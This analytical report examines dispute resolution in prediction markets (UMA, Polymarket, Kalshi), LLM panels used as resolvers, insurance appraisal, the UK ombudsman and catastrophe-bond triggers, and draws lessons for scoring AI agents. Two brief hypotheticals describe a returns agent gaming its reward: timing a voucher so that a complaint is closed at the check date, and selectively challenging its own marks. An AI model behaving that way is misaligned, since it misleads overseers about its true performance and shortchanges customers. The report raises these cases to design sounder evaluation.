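| Source | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| UMA | Up to September 2024 | 1.67% of more than 22,000 proposed answers |
| UMA | August 2025 | About 1.3% of proposals |
| Market Briefs | April 2026 | 230 contracts went to a vote, up from 79 six months earlier |
| Wall Street Journal | January to mid-May 2026 | More than 1,150 disputed markets, already above the total for 2025 |

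The first figure comes from UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024) and the third from Market Briefs. The last comes from Chepkova's *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's analysis. The percentages and counts could all be right, since use of the oracle grew by nearly 500% in the year before August 2025 and the number of disputes could have risen even as the rate fell. Some counts may also include disputes that a second proposal settled without a vote. We'd need the number of markets that closed in 2026 to tell whether disputes have become more common per market.

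A low dispute rate wouldn't prove that the other answers were right, either. People with little at stake have no reason to risk $750, so some errors may go unchallenged.

### Paying voters to agree

At the rate set in 2023, UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's staked tokens each time she misses a vote or votes against the majority, and gives them to the voters in the majority. Suppose a voter who has staked $100,000 worth of tokens thinks No is probably the correct answer but puts the chance of a Yes majority at 90%. She would lose an average of $90 by voting No (90% of $100) and $10 by voting Yes, so the payments favour Yes whatever she thinks of the evidence.

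UMA's defence draws on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who observed that strangers can often coordinate on an obvious answer without talking. Many people who had to meet a stranger in New York, but couldn't arrange where or when, would choose Times Square at noon. UMA expects the truth to be the obvious answer in a dispute, so each voter should vote for it, expecting the others to do the same.

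Hochgürtel (2026) objects in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that cases with an obvious answer rarely become disputes, because the parties would settle. The most obvious answer may also be a popular misconception, and voters who expect one another to share it will be rewarded for giving the wrong answer. An arbitrator is supposed to weigh the arguments and give reasons, but UMA's voters only have to predict how the others will vote.

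The first objection is weaker for Polymarket than for a court. A trader with $200,000 at stake can challenge a proposal for $750, so he may do so even when the answer is obvious. Newcomers' bad proposals also lead to disputes with easy answers. But both objections apply to the Iran contract, where each side had a reasonable argument. The 99% majority for Yes is weak evidence that Yes was right, because the penalty gave anyone who privately favoured No a reason to vote with the expected majority. Voters could use the Discord debate and the market price to guess which side that would be.

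A developer who hired people to review refunds and paid them for agreeing with the majority would have the same problem. Mixing in some cases with known answers and paying for accuracy on those would give the reviewers a reason to look at the evidence.

### Voters with bets on the result

According to Chepkova, a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records found that in about one in five disputes, at least one UMA voter had a financial stake in the result. This contradicts UMA's description of its voters as "reasonable strangers" without a direct stake in the outcome. The analysis also found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

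Barron's (2026) found more conflicts of interest in a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had resolved by vote over four months. In 36 markets, or 72%, some of the voters had active bets, and their votes always matched their bets. The margin of error for 50 markets is about 12 percentage points, so the difference from the Journal's one in five is too large to be due to chance. The two analyses may have covered different periods or linked wallets to trading accounts in different ways.

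A trader who sincerely believes the answer is No will both buy No shares and vote No, so the matching votes don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly. A better test would compare these voters with others in the same disputes who had no bets.

But the penalty does little to discourage a dishonest vote. UMA set it so that someone who got every vote wrong would roughly break even after the rewards that all stakers receive. The voter with $100,000 in tokens risks $100. If she also holds shares that will pay $50,000 if her side wins, voting for that side is profitable on average when her vote has more than about a 0.2% chance of deciding the result. A voter would almost never have that much influence unless she held a large number of tokens.

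Agniyahu calculated that the largest voter on the Iran contract controlled 16.7% of the voting power and the top seven controlled 50.3%, all of which reportedly went to Yes. His conclusion that these seven decided the outcome overstates their power, because an answer needs 65% of the staked tokens and nearly all the other votes also went to Yes. The seven could still have blocked a No result, and their support made Yes a safer choice for anyone who expected them to vote that way.

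Polymarket calls the token holders "an impartial arbiter" on its website, according to Barron's. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has described the process as "messy" and said improvements are coming. UMA argues that voters' financial stake in the system is the ultimate safeguard. The community group UMA.rocks removed a prominent voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets where he held positions. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

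Scout has a point about expertise, since people who follow a question closely are more likely to have bet on it. A retailer can avoid this conflict of interest more easily than an anonymous voting system can, because it can identify its reviewers and keep them off cases that affect their pay. Insurance appraisal instead lets each side choose an appraiser. A language model that reproduces UMA's resolutions would have no stake in the outcome, but it could also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

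### A sale that became public a day late

In another dispute that month, everyone eventually accepted the facts. The contract asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May.

Polymarket posted a clarification that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify, and on 3 June the token holders voted No. Polymarket's rules allow clarifications when something unforeseen happens, provided they don't change the fundamental intent of the question. Voters are supposed to take clarifications into account, so the company has some influence over a vote it doesn't formally control.

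Two traders with Yes shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices. They argue that the company changed the question from whether Strategy sold bitcoin to whether the public knew about the sale in time, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The rules had named information from Strategy as the main source. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reported that the traders want an injunction and damages, including the $1 per share that a Yes result would have paid.

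Rules for scoring agents can be ambiguous in the same way. Under Inngest's 30-day limit for software fixes, it may be unclear whether an agent gets a zero if its fix ships on day 29 but isn't recorded until day 31. The developer should state one deadline for the event and a later one for evidence of it.

### Kalshi's named sources and internal review

Kalshi, Polymarket's main US rival, settles disputes itself rather than by vote. Its contracts name the sources that determine the result, and an internal committee can review unclear cases. The exchange operates under rules filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Traders know which company made the decision and which regulator oversees it. But the company that wrote an unclear question also decides what it meant, and DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*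 notes that the review isn't independent of Kalshi.

Kalshi's approach doesn't remove the ambiguity. In February 2026, Kalshi called the rapper Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on its own disputed version of the bet, according to an Associated Press headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page. Millions of people had watched the show, so the difficulty was presumably in deciding what counted rather than in establishing what happened. An agent that made the same forecast on both sites could have received different scores. Developers who compare agents should therefore use the same resolver for all of them and record which one they used.

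### Moving the price before it counts

Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts seem to avoid these problems. They pay according to bitcoin's market price at the end of each period, which a data feed supplies automatically, so nobody has to interpret a word like "permanent". But unlike someone betting on a peace deal, a trader can easily influence the outcome by buying or selling bitcoin.

Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months, according to *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026). They found bursts of buying or selling on the Binance exchange in the final seconds, followed by sharp reversals after the contracts had settled, as we'd expect if traders were pushing the price just long enough to win their bets. The researchers estimated that the suspected manipulation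 moved a net $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones, or about $80 per contract. The gross profit of 821 suspected manipulators was $8.2 million.

The suspicious pattern largely disappeared in contracts that lasted 15 minutes. The researchers also suggested settling on an average price over time. Suppose a trader can raise the price by $60 for the last five seconds. That moves the final price by the full $60 but the average over the last minute by only $5, because the higher price lasted for a twelfth of that time. To move the average by $60, the trader would have to keep the price up for the whole minute, which would cost far more.

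A returns agent could learn a similar trick if its reward depended on whether a customer had an open complaint at midnight on day 30. It might offer her a voucher that evening to close the complaint, even if she would probably reopen it the next day. Counting the days with an open complaint over the whole period would make this less rewarding, as would checking on a random date the agent can't predict.

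## Language models as judges of disputed outcomes

UMA's voters take days to settle a dispute, and some of them have bets on the result. A language model can read the rules and the news within minutes and has no money at stake. Its accuracy is hard to measure because the reference answer for a disputed question is usually another resolver's decision.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) compared language models' answers with Polymarket's final results. Of the 140,582 events on Polymarket by late October 2025, users had disputed 558, and 259 of those had a final result. Five models searched the web and applied Polymarket's rules to each of the 259. Each model answered three times per event, and the researchers used its majority answer.

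| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three models are within four questions of one another, so the test can't rank them. Repeating an answer is also a poor sign of accuracy. The search version of GPT-4o repeated its answers more often than the ordinary version but matched fewer results.

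### What a match with the final result means

Many of these disputes were probably easy. More than half of the challenges that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* arose because someone had proposed an answer before the question was due to resolve, and spotting that is mostly a matter of checking dates. Some of the 259 questions may also never have gone to a vote. Wen and colleagues' example of a typical history is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's procedure, that sequence means nobody challenged the second proposal.

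More searching would not have resolved other disputes. In one market, traders traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, and others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he had no tie. The token holders chose No. Liu and colleagues point out that a question like this may have no single correct answer, so a model's answer of Yes wasn't necessarily a mistake.

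The final result can also be plainly wrong. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April settled as Yes, although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. A model that correctly answered No would have lost a point in a test like Wen and colleagues'. DeepSeek's 27 mismatches could therefore be its own errors, the resolvers' errors or differences of interpretation. Some of its 232 matches could also be mistakes it shared with the resolvers.

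The models may also have found the answers online. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the decision, but that didn't block their access to news stories about the settlement. Even a model that followed the instruction could have relied on the market price. A stricter test would hide such pages, as Afifi and colleagues did for their forecasting agent.

### Predicting disputes from the rules

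Predicting disputes would let a developer fix unclear criteria before any agent started work. Wen and colleagues tested whether four models could predict disputes, giving them 12 worked examples and the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events. Random guessing would have been right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57.0%, and GPT-4o scored only 40.0%.

Even the best result would have little practical use, because disputes are rare. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed events and 20% of the others. If 15 questions in 1,000 end in a dispute, Claude would flag about 200 questions, including five of the 15 that end in a dispute.

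Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events, such as conflicting reports, and hardly at all on the wording. GPT-4o's result casts some doubt on this, because reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, which is too far from 50% to be luck in a sample of 1,098. The rules and dates must contain some clue that the models misread.

### Why three models are barely better than one

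Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models would catch one another's mistakes on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Unlike Wen and colleagues' questions, these weren't selected for being disputed. For each question, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 received the same search results (ten at most) and answered yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

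| Method | Matched Kalshi's settlement |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate, then a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by 12 questions. Three models that were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would have reached about 91%:

0.82³ + (3 × 0.82² × 0.18) = 0.914

The models were often wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too 77% of the time. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models read estimates that added up to about $825 billion, but answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. Kalshi had settled the question as Yes, so a majority vote among the models would also have been wrong.

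Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to express this loss. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about this many independent votes:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

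*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges even when all ten agreed, and that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove their shared errors. Giving the models different evidence might help more. To compare the reasoning of three models, Kota gave them the same sources, so a gap in the search results misled all of them. For example, none of the sources mentioned that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, and all three models said he wouldn't.

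### Debate

In the debate version, each model first answered alone. It then received the other two models' anonymous answers and reasoning, and could revise its answer. The final accuracy of 76.11% was lower than that of any model working alone.

Kota's explanation is that models abandoned correct answers in response to confident but mistaken arguments from other models. Earlier researchers had found that debate greatly improved models' arithmetic, where a model can check every step of an argument. It is harder to check whether evidence satisfies a rule, so a fluent but wrong argument can be as persuasive as a correct one.

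This did happen, but too rarely to account for the result. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two correct answers, yet the debate version got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote. The three models' final answers were right 75.8% of the time on average, so their answers before the debate must have been right about 75.9% of the time. The same models were right 82.0% of the time when they worked alone.

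Almost all the damage therefore came before any model had read another's argument. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent test, but something must have differed, perhaps the instructions. The study is only weak evidence that debate is harmful. It also gives little reason to use debate, since the models were right on only 57% of the 58 questions where debate led them to agree.

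### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Disagreement between the models is more useful as a warning. Kota proposes settling a question automatically only if all three models agree and their average confidence is high, and sending the rest to people. The dividing line for confidence was 0.91, the median in the study. These are the results converted to 1,000 questions:

| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy | Expected errors |
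|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 474 | 97.87% | 10 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 349 | 75.42% | 86 |
| Split two to one | 177 | 57.82% | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 82.93% | 171 |

If the models decided everything by majority, they would make 171 errors. Under Kota's rule they settle 474 questions with 10 errors, and people decide the other 526. The total then depends on h, the share that people get right:

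expected errors = 10 + 526 × (1 − h)

If reviewers are right 95% of the time, the total falls to 36. The rule stops being worthwhile if reviewers are right less than 69% of the time, because the models are right that often on the same 526 questions.

Careful review also takes time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, with help from AI. At that rate, reviewing 526 questions would take 114 hours. A developer could save 76 hours by accepting every unanimous answer and reviewing only the 177 splits, but with 95% accurate reviewers, total errors would rise from 36 to 105. The extra review would therefore take a little over an hour for each error it prevents.

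The 97.87% figure may be optimistic for new questions because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same data. It is based on 12 errors in 563 questions, so the true number per 1,000 could plausibly be from 6 to 17. The uncertainty is even wider because the 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate markets. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% for sports to 58% for questions about companies. A retailer would have to choose a threshold using its own refunds, then test it on other refunds.

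No reviewer would see the 10 errors on which the models confidently agreed. A random audit could find them, but it would have to be fairly large, since checking 50 of the 474 would find about one error.

### Newer models and a human answer key

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used language models instead of market settlements to determine the correct answers. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions.

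The system got four of the 100 wrong. Allowing for chance, Bosse and colleagues put its error rate at 4.9%, with a range from 1.6% to 9.8%. That is much lower than Kota's 17%, but the questions were also clearer. Unlike refund disputes, they had passed a screening in which AI checkers reviewed more than 14,000 candidates and kept only those they rated "great" for clarity and almost certain to be resolvable by an agent.

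Two of the four errors were failures to annul. The expert judged that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, because the source named in the rules hadn't published the data, and the system annulled only one of them. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept a search snippet without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

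Kota's models had no such option, since they had to answer yes or no to every question. When ten search results contained only old forecasts of the S&P 500, all three models treated the lack of a reported price as proof that the index hadn't reached its target. Kota suggests letting models abstain. UMA's experimental bot can already answer that it is too early to tell, which suits the most common kind of dispute. A model judging the headphones refund on 16 March should have been able to give that answer.

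All the models in these studies now have stronger successors, which should misread fewer sources and miss fewer dates. But even a stronger model can't determine what a retailer meant by "damage" if the retailer never decided what the word covers.

### Letting a model challenge the answer key

An agent's apparent errors may be evidence that the answer key is wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Duke, Amazon and Boston University, uses this principle to test models that check facts in AI-written research reports.

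The researchers first asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to label claims in their own fields, including hidden test claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The tasks are different, but if reviewers were that inaccurate on the 526 difficult questions above, they would make more errors than the models.

Huang and colleagues then made the labels revisable:

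1. A fact-checking model gives its own verdict on each claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor compares this with the argument for the current label, and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

With specialists as auditors and a stronger model in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, specialists switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one on 22.4% of the claims, and from a correct answer to the model's wrong one on 2.8%. Comparing two arguments seems to be easier than assessing a claim from scratch. The three rounds of auditing took about a third of the specialists' total time.

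The gain may be smaller than it looks, because some of it could come from specialists growing more suspicious in general. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

Here too, the specialist and the model sometimes made the same error, which left 11.2% of the hidden claims with the wrong label after the first audit. Labels can also drift towards the tendencies of the models used to challenge them, so Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

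Letting a returns agent contest its own marks would create a further bias. The agent would gain by challenging good refunds that the retailer had marked as errors, but would have no reason to report bad refunds marked as correct. Its score would drift above its true accuracy even if every successful challenge were justified. The retailer could correct for this by also auditing a random sample of unchallenged marks. It should keep dated versions of the marks and rescore older agents whenever the marks change. Otherwise, a new agent could appear better than its predecessor only because someone had corrected the marks.

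## Disputed insurance claims: appraisal, ombudsmen and automatic triggers

A claims department has to settle with each customer, with money at stake on both sides, whereas an actuary's reserve for unreported claims only has to be right in total. US home insurance policies usually refer disagreements about the cost of damage to appraisers. In the UK, customers can take most kinds of insurance complaint to an ombudsman, who decides them without a court. Some contracts avoid these disputes by paying automatically when a measurement, such as the air pressure in a hurricane, passes an agreed level.

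### How appraisal works

In this invented example, hail damages the roof of a house in Texas.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The owner reports the damage to her insurer |
| 20 May | The insurer's adjuster inspects the roof, finds damage on one side and offers $8,000 |
| 10 June | The owner sends a roofer's estimate of $30,000 for a new roof, but the insurer keeps to its offer |
| 12 August | The owner demands an appraisal, and each side then names an appraiser |
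| October | Her appraiser values the damage at $27,000 and the insurer's at $12,000, so they turn to an umpire |
| 21 February | The umpire proposes $25,000 and the owner's appraiser accepts, which settles the amount |

In the Texas Department of Insurance's *Appraisal Experience Data Call Report* (2024), the median home appraisal began 101 days after the claim, and the median appraisal with an umpire took another 193 days.

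An appraisal clause in the insurance policy sets the procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2010) quoted one such clause in a dispute between the Woodwards and their insurer, Liberty Mutual. Under that clause, each side has 20 days to name a competent, independent appraiser. If the appraisers can't agree on an umpire within 15 days, either side can ask a judge to choose one. Under an industry-standard wording in *Insurance Adjustment and Appraisals* (2013), any figure that two of the three accept is binding. Each side pays its own appraiser and half of the other costs.

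The two-out-of-three rule discourages extreme valuations. If the owner's appraiser insisted on $60,000, the umpire could agree on a much lower figure with the insurer's appraiser. An umpire normally earns the same fee whichever side does better, whereas Polymarket's token holders lose money by voting against the majority.

Courts rarely overturn an appraisal award. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Appraisal in Homeowners Policies* (2018) lists only three grounds for doing so, including that the appraisers had no authority to make the award.

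### Amount and coverage

Appraisers decide how much the damage costs, but they cannot decide whether the policy covers it. If the insurer argues that the policy had lapsed before the storm, a court decides that question. Under the industry wording, the insurer can still deny the claim after an appraisal, so the appraisers could set the loss at $25,000 and the owner could still receive nothing.

The two questions are harder to separate when damage has several possible causes. In *State Farm Lloyds v. Johnson* (2009), the insurer's inspector found hail damage only along the ridge of a roof, while the owner's contractor wanted to replace the whole roof. State Farm argued that a court should decide what damage the hail had caused. The Texas Supreme Court sent the case to appraisal, because appraisers can't price hail damage without separating it from other damage. The ruling matters widely because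 almost every Texas home and car policy has an appraisal clause, as the court wrote in a passage that Loyd and Grabouski quote.

Itemised awards help to separate the amount of a loss from the question of whether the policy covers it. The US government's flood policy requires appraisers to state the loss for each item separately, according to FEMA's *Proper Invocation and Usage of the Appraisal Clause Provisions* (2013). If a court later finds that the policy doesn't cover one item, the court can subtract that item's amount without a new appraisal.

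The argument in the headphones case was about who had cracked the hinge, not about the $80, so an appraisal wouldn't have settled it. An appraisal could have helped if the retailer had refunded only $50 because of scratches. A developer who records coverage and amount separately can distinguish an agent that misreads the refund rules from one that misjudges prices.

### Evidence, part payment and good faith

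A customer who rejects an offer should first send the insurer more evidence, such as a contractor's estimate, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *What if my insurance isn't paying enough?* The adjuster may have overlooked something.

Courts need a rule for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. In the US, the customer generally has to prove that the loss falls within the policy, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. A similar rule could greatly change an agent's score. Suppose that of 100 refunds, 80 are clearly right, 8 are clearly wrong and 12 are unresolved. The agent's accuracy is 92% if the retailer has to prove that a refund was wrong, but 80% if the customer has to prove that it was right.

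Insurers often have to pay the part of a claim they accept before the rest is settled. California gives them 30 days from accepting all or part of a claim to pay the undisputed amount. Under that rule, the owner of the damaged roof would receive $8,000 by late June, and only the other $17,000 would depend on the appraisal.

A developer can score agents in the same way. If an agent refunds three items for a total of $240 and a card issuer is still reviewing one $80 item, the developer can score the other $160 immediately and leave the $80 unscored until the issuer decides.

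Customers can also reopen a claim if they find more damage, but usually only for a limited time. Florida homeowners have one year from the date of the loss to file or reopen a claim, and 18 months to claim for additional damage. Developers need a similar deadline after which an agent's scores are final, or the scores will keep changing.

An insurer can profit by stalling, since it keeps the money in the meantime. US law therefore imposes a duty of good faith. In Texas, an insurer breaches this duty if it denies or delays payment once its liability is reasonably clear, and it may owe damages as well as the claim. A retailer that judges its own agent's refund decisions has a similar conflict of interest, because it holds most of the records and saves money when it rules against the customer.

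### Cost, delay and partisan appraisers

The Texas report gives unusually detailed evidence on how appraisal works in practice. It covers claims that customers filed with 12 large insurance groups between July 2020 and June 2023.

| | Home insurance | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payable claims that went to appraisal | 1.7% | Under 0.02% |
| Median increase over the insurer's first offer | $18,127 | $3,571 |
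| Median length without an umpire | 74 days | 21 days |
| Median length with an umpire | 193 days | 114 days |
| Average cost to the insurer | $2,840 | $567 |

About 97% of home appraisal awards were higher than the insurer's first offer. That doesn't prove insurers' offers are usually too low, because customers demanded 99% of these appraisals and few would pay for one without expecting to gain. The claims that never reached appraisal may include many fair offers, as well as low offers to customers who couldn't afford to dispute them. Two insurance groups also accounted for more than 80% of the home appraisals, so the figures may be a poor guide to other insurers.

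Appraisal is too expensive for small disputes. The report has no figures for customers' costs, but if customers spent as much as insurers did, an average home appraisal cost the two sides about $5,700 in total. That is about a quarter of the average $22,600 increase over the first offer. The regulator says appraisal can be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, but it doesn't compare their costs.

Delay comes partly from the appraisal clause insurers write, which sets no deadline for a judge to choose an umpire or for the final decision, according to IRMI's *In praise or not of the appraisal clause in homeowners policies*. A tenth of Texas home appraisals took more than 247 days. Texas Watch, a consumer group, complains in *Texans need fair appraisal* of procedural traps that let insurers stall. Insurers demanded only about 1% of home appraisals, so their tactical demands can't explain most of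 the delay, but they could still be slow to cooperate after a customer demanded one. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Texas Proposed Appraisal Rules* (2026) would make insurers amend their clauses and tell customers how appraisal works.

Critics also object that appraisers take sides. In PropertyCasualty360's *Appraisal clause requires disinterested appraisers* (2017), a customer's representative complains that an insurer appointed the builder whose estimate had caused the dispute. Claims Journal's *Appraisal Provisions In Property Policies* (2008) reports that a Florida court accepted a customer's appraiser who was working for a contingent fee, even though the policy required a "disinterested" one. An appraiser paid 10% of the award earns an extra $1,000 for every $10,000 added to it.

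An umpire can overrule a partisan appraiser, and appraisers usually agree without one. Only 16% of the Texas home appraisals needed an umpire. But agreement may just be a compromise between two partisans. *Appraisal and the Property Insurance Appraisal Clause* (2021) recommends that Arizona set legal qualifications for appraisers and umpires and regulate how umpires are chosen.

The Texas regulator also reports that the rate of lawsuits after home appraisals fell from 10.9% for the first year's claims to 0.9% for the third year's. Much of this drop could be due to newer claims having had less time to lead to lawsuits. Insurers reported their data in 2024, when the oldest claims had been open to lawsuits for more than three years and the newest for about one. Before comparing the two years, the regulator would need to estimate how many lawsuits were still to come, much as actuaries estimate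 later claims for a recent accident year.

### The UK ombudsman

Parliament set up the Financial Ombudsman Service as a free alternative to the courts. A customer must complain to the insurer first, and can go to the ombudsman if the reply is unsatisfactory or doesn't come within eight weeks. The ombudsman can consider coverage, amount and delay together, and decides what is fair and reasonable. A final decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue.

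This wider remit matters because few complaints are only about money. *Buildings insurance complaints hit 10 year high* (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2024) reports that 41% of recent buildings insurance complaints were about a declined claim, 23% were about delay and only 8% were about the claim's value. Delay was still a concern in November 2026, when the ombudsman and the financial regulator urged insurers to take more responsibility for it (Hughes, 2026, *FCA and FOS tell insurers to take ownership of claims delays*).

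The Financial Ombudsman Service received 110,500 complaints from April to September 2026, including 25,800 about insurance, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). The service's own *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026) covers the first half of that period. In that quarter, the service upheld 26% of complaints, meaning it changed the outcome in the customer's favour. It closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier. The customer's full wait is longer, because it also includes the time the insurer took to reply and any time before the investigation began.

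Changes in the mix of cases can distort these figures. Without complaints about commission on car loans, the share upheld would have been 30%. Total complaints fell by 21% in a year, but complaints customers made without a representative rose by 29%, from about 37,200 to 48,100. Someone who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that customers were more satisfied.

### Why complaints are a poor sample

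The ombudsman upheld 33% of buildings insurance complaints from April to June 2026, according to BCIS's *Buildings insurance complaints highlight need for reliable data* (2026). Most customers never complain, and insurers themselves uphold more than half of the complaints they receive, according to Which?'s *Home and travel claims*. Only the remaining disputes should reach the ombudsman, so the 33% can't be read as the share of all claims that insurers get wrong.

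This invented example follows 10,000 claims through the process and assumes that the ombudsman always decides correctly.

| | Wrongly decided claims | Rightly decided claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 |
| The customer complains to the insurer | 300 | 180 |
| The insurer upholds the complaint | 250 | 0 |
| The customer goes on to the ombudsman | 25 | 50 |

The insurer got 5% of claims wrong, but the ombudsman upholds 25 of 75 complaints, or 33%. Now suppose the insurer is more stubborn and upholds only 150 complaints. If half of the other 150 customers with good cases go to the ombudsman, the ombudsman will uphold 75 of 125 complaints, or 60%. The share upheld has risen because the insurer handles complaints badly, even though its original decisions are no worse than before.

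*Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that research by the consumer group Which? found the ombudsman sided with customers in more than half of home insurance cases. That is far above the 33% figure, so the two probably cover different sets of cases.

Complaints about a returns agent would also be biased. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly anyone complains about receiving too much money. A developer who counted only upheld complaints as errors would reward the agent for approving every refund.

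### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond pays out based on a measurement rather than an assessment of damage. Investors put up money in return for interest, and lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster occurs. In 2024, the World Bank issued a $150 million bond that covered Jamaica against hurricanes.

The contract divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at the storm's centre. Stronger hurricanes have lower central pressure. If a storm crossed a box with its pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica would receive between 30% and 100% of the money, depending on how low the pressure was. Suppose a box had a threshold of 950 millibars and paid in full at 920. A storm at 935 millibars would pay:

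30% + 70% × (950 − 935) ÷ (950 − 920) = 65%, or $97.5 million.

A reading of 950 would pay $45 million, but 951 would pay nothing.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's central pressure stayed above the bond's thresholds. Artemis's *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* reports that the pressure was 959 millibars around the closest approach and then rose, while the thresholds were about 950 and 940 in the two boxes the storm crossed. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl* calculates that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. A Moody's researcher said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) that the pressure missed the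 threshold by only one or two millibars, but Artemis's readings fit Meenan's figure better.

### Was Beryl a failure of the trigger?

Basis risk is the risk that a trigger doesn't match the real loss. Meenan estimates that Beryl cost Jamaica's government between $85 million and $200 million, so a payment of zero looks like a clear example. In *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) argue that the rigid thresholds protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. They propose adding "soft" triggers, such as a declared state of emergency.

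Meenan replies that the bond was never meant for storms like Beryl. It was designed to pay about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years. Jamaica also had other sources of money, including $26.9 million from a regional insurance fund. The storm record is short, but the difference between a one-in-five-year storm and a one-in-42-year storm is large enough to support Meenan's case. Soft triggers would also bring back the problem of who judges, since a government that declares an emergency would help decide its own payout.

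World Bank officials told Fortune that a bond that paid out more often would cost more. Jamaica's next bond, described in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), shows that market conditions also affect the cost.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Chance of a payout each year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Average expected payout per year | $2.25 million | $4.96 million |
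| Yearly cost, from the risk margin | $10.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Cost per dollar of expected payout | $4.67 | $2.72 |

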